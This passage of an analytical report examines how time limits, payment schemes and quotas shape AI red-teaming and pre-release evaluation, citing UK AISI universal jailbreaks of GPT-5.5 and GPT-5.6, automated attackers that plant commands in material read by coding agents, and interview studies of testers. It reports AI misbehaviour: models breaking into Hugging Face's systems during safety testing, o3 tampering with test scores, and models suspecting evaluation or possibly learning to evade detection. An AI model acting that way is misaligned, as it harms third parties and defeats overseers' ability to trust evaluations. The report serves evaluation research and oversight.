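| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evaluator with the longest access | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | Evaluator with the longest access | More than 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 | Evaluator with the longest access | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute |
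| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | About 1 week, from 22 September 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR | "Limited window" | METR |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | More than a month | OpenAI |

These figures do not show a steady decline, and they are hard to compare because some describe one evaluator and others describe a company's most favoured evaluator. The complaints to Axios are consistent with OpenAI giving its contractors a month for GPT-5.6 if developers treat some testers better than others.

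The length of access also doesn't show how much testing was possible. A month on a slow shared connection could allow fewer attempts than a week without a cap. Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could send more requests than ordinary customers but still faced explicit caps. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it set no such limits, but did not say how long access lasted. The index has no information on this for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

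### The failed retest of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 is the clearest recent case in which the last step of testing, verifying the updated safeguards, was missing. In six hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given it. The jailbreak also worked in long sessions in which the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it sent the institute had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the updates worked. OpenAI says so in its system card for GPT-5.5, and the institute gave the same account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

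Correcting a faulty configuration and testing again takes a few more days. OpenAI released the model without the confirmation a retest would have provided. It is unclear whether the launch date was the reason, but a test scheduled for the end of the testing window leaves no time for a retest if something goes wrong.

OpenAI had also hired outside red teams to attack the cyber safeguards, and it reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak these teams had found and verified. This shows that the repairs worked against those known attacks, but it does not cover the jailbreak from UK AISI and cannot show how the safeguards would hold up against a tester who adapts the attack after each repair.

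UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on the next model, GPT-5.6. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A working retest of GPT-5.5 would therefore probably have found another jailbreak too.

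### Early checkpoints and released models

An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model and its safeguards may change before release. OpenAI gave UK AISI an early version of o3's safeguards, for example. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

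A model can change a great deal between its first demonstration and its release, as o3 did. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a preview version with ARC Prize, the foundation behind the visual puzzle test ARC-AGI. Simon Willison, a software developer who covered the event live, recorded scores of 75.7% at a low computing setting and 87.5% at a high one. The foundation tested o3 again after its release, and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one. The settings may not have meant the same amount of computing in both tests, which could explain part of the drop.

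This comparison does not refute OpenAI's reply, because the preview was several months old, the checkpoints that safety testers received may have been much closer to the final model, and ARC-AGI measures reasoning, not safety. But it does support The Decoder's advice, drawn from the analysis, to treat results from unpublished models with caution. The released model was weaker than the tested one, so an evaluator who relied on the preview would have overestimated the risk. An evaluator will underestimate the risk if a model becomes more capable or easier to jailbreak after the test.

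System cards seldom let a reader judge how much the tested checkpoints differed from the released model. OpenAI says that evaluators of GPT-5.5 received "representative" checkpoints. One evaluator, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive people. In 22.1% of its samples, a GPT-5.5 checkpoint showed that it suspected it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The later card for GPT-5.6 reports Apollo's figure for "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint" as 43%. The two cards don't give enough detail to tell whether Apollo used different tests or scoring, or whether the two checkpoints behaved differently.

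It is probably best to give evaluators an early checkpoint, so they can build their tools and look for flaws, and then the final one, so they can repeat the important tests. OpenAI says it provided both to the outside assessors of o3 and GPT-5, and METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the repeat tests come at the end of the testing window, when evaluators have the least time. METR's results for o3 came from earlier checkpoints, even though OpenAI says assessors also received the launch candidates.

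### How developers answer the complaints

According to TechBriefly, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded to the 2025 reports by saying the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also argued that automation had made its tests more efficient. It said that no agreed standard required tests involving fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

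The argument about automation has some merit. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, a scale that a team of people could hardly have matched in a few weeks. With OpenAI's blocking systems switched off, the best jailbreak from these searches let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, an attacker using this jailbreak could at first solve 10% of the tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

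Yet the experts at UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. Automation saved time in one part of the search, but human testers were still needed. Time pressure can also affect how developers use automation, as when Anthropic, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the tests of that same model.

OpenAI's treatment of its contractors is better evidence against the charge of haste. The four private firms got access on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the company published the system card. OpenAI revised its safeguards as the firms reported their findings, and it says it addressed all of the findings before the launch. The firms could also read the reasoning of the program that monitors the model and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which real attackers can't do. Because the firms had worked on earlier launches, they already knew something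 of the system and could spend more of the five weeks looking for weaknesses.

Other forms of access can also save time. OpenAI has given some evaluators models with fewer safeguards so that they can measure dangerous capabilities without first finding a jailbreak. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its fine-tuning experiments instead of repeating them. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its method. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to run such experiments, so a review may often be the only realistic option. But the reviewers still depend on the developer to have run the right experiments.

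Developers also point to their work after release. OpenAI continues its automated attacks on GPT-5.6, and a response team reproduces newly reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests the repair. OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 Sol with strict cyber safeguards, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It intends to reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users as it learns from real use. Starting with strict safeguards is sensible when testing is incomplete, because the company can correct an excessive refusal more easily than a leaked attack method.

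However, monitoring cannot fully replace the lost days of testing. It delays part of the retest until after the release, and an attacker who succeeds in the meantime keeps whatever the model produced. It also offers little protection for models that people run on their own computers, because the developer cannot see the requests or update the safeguards.

### Testing during training

Some evaluators think the dispute over how many days or weeks to test before a release misses the larger danger. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reports. He argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or the developer's internal tests. If so, evaluators should examine models during training, because a longer window just before launch would come too late.

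In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing the attack. A later release date could not have prevented this. Developers' staff may also use a model widely before outsiders have examined it. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI introduced GPT-5 broadly inside the company before outside evaluators had finished their safety tests. By contrast, xAI and Z.ai reported that they waited until outside tests had ended before introducing their models broadly to their own staff.

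METR reached a similar view after testing o3. It said that outsiders can give only limited assurances by evaluating a fully trained model, and that testing during development might be necessary. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that a test before release cannot determine whether a future model that shows less bad behaviour has improved or has learned to avoid detection. To tell the difference, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

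Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for harm a model causes on its own initiative. It is weaker for misuse by the public, because outsiders usually cannot use the model until it is released, and the safeguards against misuse are often unfinished until shortly before then. Testing during training would not have shown whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. It would also widen the checkpoint gap, because an evaluator who starts months earlier tests a model that will change more before its release.

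The two kinds of testing can still help each other. An evaluator who has followed a model through training already has a working connection, a suitable harness and some idea of where the model is weak. In the ten-day schedule, that could save the day of setup and much of the elicitation, leaving time for the retest even if the final version arrived three days late. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, better isolation of the models and monitoring all help, but that none of them solves the underlying difficulty of building a secure container for something much smarter than the people who build it.

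## How the form of payment steers testers

Testers who have enough time still have to decide how long to search and which flaws to look for. The form of payment affects both decisions because it greatly changes how much they earn for the same hour of work.

### What another 50 hours would earn

Suppose a tester has done the minimum that a client expects and could spend another 50 hours on the same chatbot. The tester could collect common flaws, which take two hours each, or pursue one rare flaw that takes all 50 hours. With invented but plausible prices, the extra income would be:

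| Form of payment | 50 hours on common flaws | 50 hours on one rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $10,000 for the project | $0 | $0 |
| Day rate of $1,000 for eight hours | $6,250 | $6,250 |
| $25 per test case, at 12 minutes for a simple case | $6,250 | $25 |
| Bounty of $500 per common flaw and $5,000 per rare one | $12,500 | $5,000 |
| Salary from a grant | $0 | $0 |

Under a fixed price, each added hour lowers the tester's hourly income. A tester paid $10,000 earns $250 an hour by stopping after 40 hours, but only $125 an hour by working 80. If another client would pay $125 an hour, a tester who spends 50 more hours on the chatbot gives up $6,250. A fixed price therefore encourages testers to look for flaws they can find early. Concern for their reputation may keep them going longer, but only if somebody is likely to learn what they missed.

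A day rate pays testers the same per day whether a search is quick or slow, so they have no financial reason to avoid the slow one. It also gives them a reason to work slowly, so clients usually cap the number of days. Even with a cap, testers gain nothing by stopping early.

Paying per task encourages testers to look for flaws that show up in a single short exchange, since a tester who spends 50 hours following up one strange answer earns $25 for the one case.

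A bounty favours common flaws while any remain unclaimed. The bounty for the rare flaw would have to be $12,500 to make it equally attractive, and searching for it would still be a gamble. If the search takes 50 hours on average and the rate of discovery is constant, a tester has a 37% chance of finding nothing in 50 hours. Once others have claimed the common flaws, though, a large enough prize can make the rare ones worth pursuing.

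Actual prizes vary widely. Quinn, of the technology news site DIGIT, reports that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 findings, with an average payout of $590.95 over the latest three months, and that Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Someone who wants to earn $100 an hour could spend about six hours on a finding that pays the average. They could spend 250 hours pursuing the $25,000 prize if they were certain to succeed, but only 25 if their chance was one in ten. Testers spent thousands of hours on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and $25,000 would be far too little to pay for that much work at that rate.

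A bounty's rules also determine which flaws are worth reporting. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which text from an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. A hijack that works 10% of the time earns nothing, although an attacker who tried it on ten agents would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The threshold presumably saves OpenAI's staff from checking reports they can't reproduce. The public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers only in occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

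Salaried testers at a grant-funded non-profit earn nothing extra for either search, but they lose nothing by continuing. Their organisation, however, needs its next grant and its next invitation from a developer. It will probably favour findings new enough to publish over routine work, such as retesting an old flaw.

### Why a fixed wage can be better than a bonus

The standard economic account of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider a worker whose job has several parts, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. In a simplified version with two parts, the worker chooses the efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximise:

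a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the bonuses per unit of effort, and C is the burden of that effort on the worker in fatigue and lost time. C depends only on the total effort, not on how the worker divides it.

Suppose a red-teamer divides effort between filing cases and investigating them deeply. The client can count cases but can't measure depth, so it can pay a bonus only for cases. With any such bonus, the tester gains by moving all effort from depth to filing, because the total effort stays the same and the pay rises. A larger bonus produces more cases but no more depth. If the client pays a fixed wage instead, the tester has no financial reason to prefer either activity and may divide the effort as the client asks. This works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is an assumption of the model.

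The full model also accounts for luck, because a bonus based on a noisy measure of performance makes the worker's income unpredictable. For a single measure, a worker who dislikes risk finds this equivalent to losing ½ra²σ² of income, where r is the strength of that dislike, a is the bonus and σ² is the variance of the noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonuses should be on other tasks that compete for the same worker's attention.

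Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested. Incentives can also lead to cheating. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

An employer who pays a fixed wage can forbid the worker to take other jobs during working hours, while a firm paid a fixed price per project can spend the hours it saves on another client. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside work most strictly when performance in the main job is hard to measure. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A red team could follow this advice by paying some people per case to rerun known attacks and others a salary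 to look for new ones.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial tools.

### Bidding low to win a client

Auditors sometimes charge a new client less than the first audit costs them. *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why this can be rational. A new auditor must spend time learning the client's business, which gives the existing auditor a cost advantage in later years. It can therefore charge more than its own costs without losing the client, and firms bid low at the start to win those later profits.

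Suppose a developer plans to buy two red-team tests. Each test costs a firm $30,000 to run, and a firm new to the system must spend another $10,000 learning it. On the second test, a newcomer would have to charge $40,000 to break even, so the firm that ran the first can charge just under $40,000 and make a profit of almost $10,000. Competing firms foresee this, so they bid the first test down to about $30,000 and accept a loss of about $10,000.

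In DeAngelo's analysis, the expected profit on the second test threatens the auditor's independence, because the client can take that profit away by hiring someone else after a harsh report. The low first price doesn't itself make the auditor less independent, because the auditor can't recover that loss by changing the report. OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on the results of an assessment removes the incentive to please within one contract, but it doesn't guarantee the assessor another. The four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 had already worked on earlier launches, so they had the kind of advantage DeAngelo describes and could lose it if OpenAI hired someone else.

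Reputation can work against this pressure. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether auditors were more lenient with the clients that mattered most to their local office. Among companies that might have been in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to influence reported earnings. The paper attributes both results to auditors protecting their reputations. Concern for reputation is probably a weaker safeguard in AI testing, because a jailbreak that appears after release may be new or outside what the tester agreed to examine.

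### Lower fees and audit quality

Some evidence links lower fees to worse audits. Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014), in *Fee pressure and audit quality*, estimated a normal audit fee for each company and subtracted the fee it paid. In 2008, during the recession, a larger gap was associated with more misstatements in the audited accounts. An early version of the study covered nearly 2,000 companies, almost half of which obtained fee cuts that year, according to Compliance Week. In that version, the association appeared among clients of smaller audit firms.

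A company in trouble may both demand a discount and misstate its accounts, so these results don't prove that the discounts caused the errors. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements*, which reports on a study of 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013, suggests how discounts might lead to errors. As audit fees fell, the offices focused more on other services, such as consulting, and audit quality suffered, as measured by the corrections that clients later made to their accounts. A security firm that sells both red teaming and more profitable products could likewise be tempted to focus on those products.

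US inspection results are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Compliance Week reports that inspectors found an average failure rate of 16% at eight leading audit firms in 2009 and 37% in 2010. Fees were under pressure at the time, but stricter inspections could also have produced the increase.

### Competing for customers who want to pass

Competition can make testing more lenient even when firms can't compete on price. In New York State, licensed private garages test vehicle emissions at prices set by the state. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, raised the pass rate by less than the one before.

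A passing result can bring the driver back for service and repairs, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year. Facilities with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New facilities, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. Competition had less effect on facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave.

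Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that differences between the cars explain these results. As a further check, they used a change in New York's testing rules. The state required a tailpipe test that mechanics could manipulate for cars built before 1996, while newer cars had a computerised test from 2004. Competition increased leniency most where the results were easiest to manipulate. Earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

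The comparison with AI is imperfect because a driver only wants to pass, while a developer may want to find and fix its model's flaws. But developers also publish test results, and a clean result makes a better system card. An AI tester could be lenient without committing fraud by choosing familiar attacks or stopping early, which would be much harder to detect. The New York evidence also suggests that a minimum price alone would not be enough, because facilities that couldn't undercut each other competed by being lenient. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a broader change in how auditors are chosen and paid.

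### What is known about pay in AI testing

No study has linked the price of an AI test to the flaws it missed. Outsiders often can't find out the price. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published classify the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor who signs such a contract can't freely reveal whether OpenAI pays a fixed price or a day rate. The excerpts show only what the contracts require, not how strictly OpenAI enforces them.

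Some assessors decline OpenAI's payment, and others receive it as credits for using its models. Credits pay for the queries in automated attacks but not for staff to read the transcripts. An assessor who receives mostly credits will probably run more attacks than its staff can examine carefully.

Little is known about crowd workers' pay, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that people hired through data-work platforms carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", but the card's section on these workers gives no rates or time limits. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 transparency index, gave OpenAI zeros for disclosing how it pays the people who produce its data and for disclosing their instructions. Outsiders therefore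 can't tell whether a crowd worker who notices something odd would lose money by investigating it.

Many companies now sell AI evaluations, including the defense and technology contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. Syphard has a commercial interest in selling broader evaluations, but Curi also reports that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict a focus on performance if clients pay mainly for scores they can advertise.

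### Evaluators who refuse developers' money

METR accepts no compensation for evaluating developers' models. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most advanced models). In an earlier post, though, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding.

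METR does accept large amounts of free model use. With enough donations, it could pay to use public models instead, but donations can't replace access to unreleased models because developers don't sell it to the public.

Donors can also be unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. METR recently secured about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. But it competes for staff with companies that pay extremely well, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree.

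Some critics doubt that donations make evaluators independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support many evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, he considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to the work. Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that anyone softened an assessment. His argument is strongest as a reason why the public might distrust evaluators, and much of an outside evaluation's value depends on that trust.

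METR provides more direct evidence that the need for access affects evaluators' work. It says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of its *Frontier Risk Report* and some smaller decisions. Each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, as some had under earlier agreements, and METR stands by its conclusions. It has also published many results that developers can't have welcomed, including o3's tampering with test scores.

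Developers can also limit what evaluators find by defining the job narrowly. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some of its internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics considered their assignments very narrow. One of the organisations, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said such auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen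 these relationships.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. An evaluator who spends another hour on an unwelcome finding gets no extra pay and may risk its next invitation. Henry Papadatos, head of SaferAI, similarly told Curi that the companies' public disclosures were "only based on their goodwill".

### The price of test material

Some tests require expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that the company had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

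A benchmark with 20 such flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so the price of one flaw would pay for roughly 300 to 600 of those runs. A tester working for a fixed price would have to pay for the flaws out of its own income, which gives it a strong reason to use published ones. But a model's training data may include descriptions of a published flaw, in which case the test partly measures memory.

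One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern and suggested that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. AI models can now find such flaws, and this approach would be much cheaper. But it would also expose systems whose owners never agreed to take part in a test, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

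## Throughput targets and automated testing

A tester on a fixed salary may still have to meet a quota. A manager might count attacks per day, categories of harm covered or models cleared per month, because these numbers are easy to check and to show to a client. Each measure favours some kinds of test over others.

### What a quota leaves out

Suppose each tester must run 100 attacks in an eight-hour day. With invented but plausible times, a tester could complete:

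| Kind of test | Time for one test | Tests in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-message attack in English, scored by a program | 4 minutes | 120 |
| The same attack in a language that needs a translator | 20 minutes | 24 |
| Conversation of 30 messages | 40 minutes | 12 |
| Multi-step task for an AI agent, including setup | 4 hours | 2 |

Only the one-message attacks in English fit the quota, so testers will tend to choose them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift towards measured tasks when a bonus depends on the count. The shift can probably also happen without a bonus if managers notice who misses the target.

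Scoring also pushes testers toward harms that are easy to check. A program can check in a second whether an answer contains a banned word, but someone has to read a long conversation to judge whether a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions. Unfamiliar harms are the hardest to count, because the tester must first persuade colleagues that they are harms.

A target for the number of categories covered has a different weakness, because a team can meet it by trying a few simple attacks in each category. A team that must cover 50 categories in 80 hours has about an hour and a half for each. The total is the same whether the team searched a category for ten minutes or a week, and it doesn't count new kinds of harm that fall outside the listed categories.

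A target for models cleared per month can penalise testers for finding flaws. A team that must clear four models in 20 working days has five days for each. If it finds a serious flaw on the fourth day, the confirmation, repair and retest run into the next model's week and make the target harder to meet.

Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8 show that single-message tests are easier to run in bulk than longer conversations. Anthropic ran 600 single-message prompts about elections, half harmful and half benign, and said it would add more adversarial tests with several messages for later models. For conversations about eating disorders, it reported single-message results to a hundredth of a percentage point, while its experts reviewed the longer conversations by hand. There is no sign that a quota caused this difference, but a quota would favour single-message tests.

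### Ten thousand versions of one attack

Suppose a team tries 100 different attacks and 20 succeed, so the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, is 20%. The team then uses a program to generate 10,000 versions of one more attack, all of which fail. The number of attacks rises to 10,100 and the success rate falls to 0.2%. The testing now looks about 100 times as thorough and the model about 100 times as safe, even though the team has tried only one more idea and the model hasn't changed. The detection formulas for independent attempts would also greatly overstate the value of these 10,000 failures as evidence.

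Repeating requests is useful because models can answer the same request differently each time. In another test of Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate ones ten times each, and reported 1,220 tests. The model refused 580 of the 610 malicious attempts (95.08%). The 30 failures could have come from 30 requests that each worked once, or from three requests that worked every time. Three reliable attacks would be much more useful to a criminal. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which happened, but a table of results for each request would.

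### Red teaming as the "last pass"

The best evidence on how organisations set the bounds of this work comes from interviews. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) spoke to 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They included company employees, contractors, engineers who tested alongside their main job, university researchers and an expert in crisis management. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience.

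Some testers worked from lists of keywords. A crisis expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. At a social media company, a team of four divided up the keywords for a program that comments on users' posts, and its discussions stayed within the assigned words. Such a list is convenient for managers because it has a definite end and can be divided evenly among staff, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any word on it.

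Ren and colleagues found that companies often tested only as much as regulators required. An engineer at an online retailer said the company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would probably go after the worst offender. A company with that aim gains little from testing beyond the minimum.

Red teaming also tended to come late. Eleven of the study's interviewees said it started after the software had been built, and four said it started just before the public release. Serious findings at that stage mean expensive changes, and some managers discouraged such findings. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another contractor's team gained access to a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. The managers at first thought the team's fake disaster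 reports might make good publicity. Later they ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the weakness.

Testers also had less influence inside their organisations than the people whose work they tested. One government project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers, and in another case the whole red team was four part-time interns. Such testers can hardly demand another week for a test that adds nothing to the count.

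Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and personal referrals, so the group may not be typical even of China. Keyword lists are probably more important there than elsewhere because of rules on online content. The study collected accounts of the work and did not measure how many flaws it missed. Some accounts also describe work other than simple, repeated attacks. One manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed those. This encourages new ideas, but it means testers don't check whether the known attacks still work.

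### How instructions change the results

Testers receive a quota as part of their instructions, and the rest of the instructions matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using automation. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some automated methods stopped after a fixed number of queries, while others continued until the results stabilized. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and two tests of the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

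The team then experimented with the wording of five real sets of instructions for human testers, written at Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest versions named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked about making the poison ricin.

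The same AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five target models, for a total of 22,500. The first drafts failed, so Feffer and colleagues had the model revise each attack in response to the target's answers. A quota that counted first drafts would therefore have included thousands of useless attacks. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained. These were too many for the team to read, so another AI model scored them on a ten-point scale, with six or more counting as a success.

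The differences were moderate but consistent enough to matter:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / in most detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they named ricin. The researchers think the narrow request triggered the model's refusals. A client who tested only for ricin would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to physical-harm attacks. Overall, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target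 model, which shifted them by 1.31.

The evidence is stronger for the level of detail, which the team varied deliberately, than for examples and definitions. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so another difference between the five originals could explain their effect. A replication with a leading commercial model produced the same patterns. However, all the attackers were AI models, and human testers might respond differently.

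The experiment kept time and query limits fixed, so it can't show what a shorter deadline or a higher quota would do. It suggests that a target for successful attacks would be easy to game. A manager could probably get more successes by adding examples to the instructions, but no one could tell from the success rate whether the attacker had found new weaknesses or imitated the examples.

### What automation adds

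Automation is the main answer to throughput pressure because a program can run thousands of attacks without taking time from testers' slower work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes a tester's goals in ordinary language, chooses the attacks, runs them and drafts the report. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which sells access to the platform. They say assembling such attacks takes testers weeks by hand and hours with the agent.

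In the demonstration, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals. It made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, or 43 a minute, and the tester wrote no code. The agent also built up to harmful requests over long conversations and translated requests into other languages, which are methods that quotas discourage human testers from using. Automation can therefore reduce the work that some slow tests require, as well as increase the number of fast ones.

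The headline attack success rate of 85% appears to count some refusals as successes. The 7,727 attempts belonged to 674 attacks, and the software recorded 573 "findings", which matches the 85% figure. But it classed only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. It classed the other 253 as refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Counting only full and partial jailbreaks gives a success rate of 62.5%. That is still a poor result for the model, but a team with a target for findings would have a reason to prefer the higher number.

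Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent may misunderstand a goal or choose a weak attack, and nobody has compared its choices with those of human experts. The AI model that scores the answers can be wrong. No fixed collection of attacks is complete, and the demonstration used only a few of those available. The company says a full assessment takes days. No human team did the same work for comparison, so the demonstration shows that the agent is fast but not how much time it saves.

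Practitioners have been more sceptical. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One contractor, who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, had ChatGPT rewrite single items in many versions, and his team adopted the method. This made the small team more productive, but the new versions repeated the same false claims.

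The quality of an automated attacker can matter far more than the number of its attempts. Anthropic reported a clear example in September 2026. Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker to hide commands in material that AI coding agents read, and then trained a stronger one for longer on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on and the special detectors for such attacks off, the shares of attempts that succeeded were:

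| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 looked more robust than both Fable models against the older attacker but less robust than either against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the test harsher than real conditions because Gray Swan trained both attackers on the scenarios used in it. With the detectors on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts against Opus 5. Still, running the older attacker ten times as often would have taught a developer almost nothing about this weakness.

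The older attacker succeeded in only 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can keep trying.

### Work that still needs people

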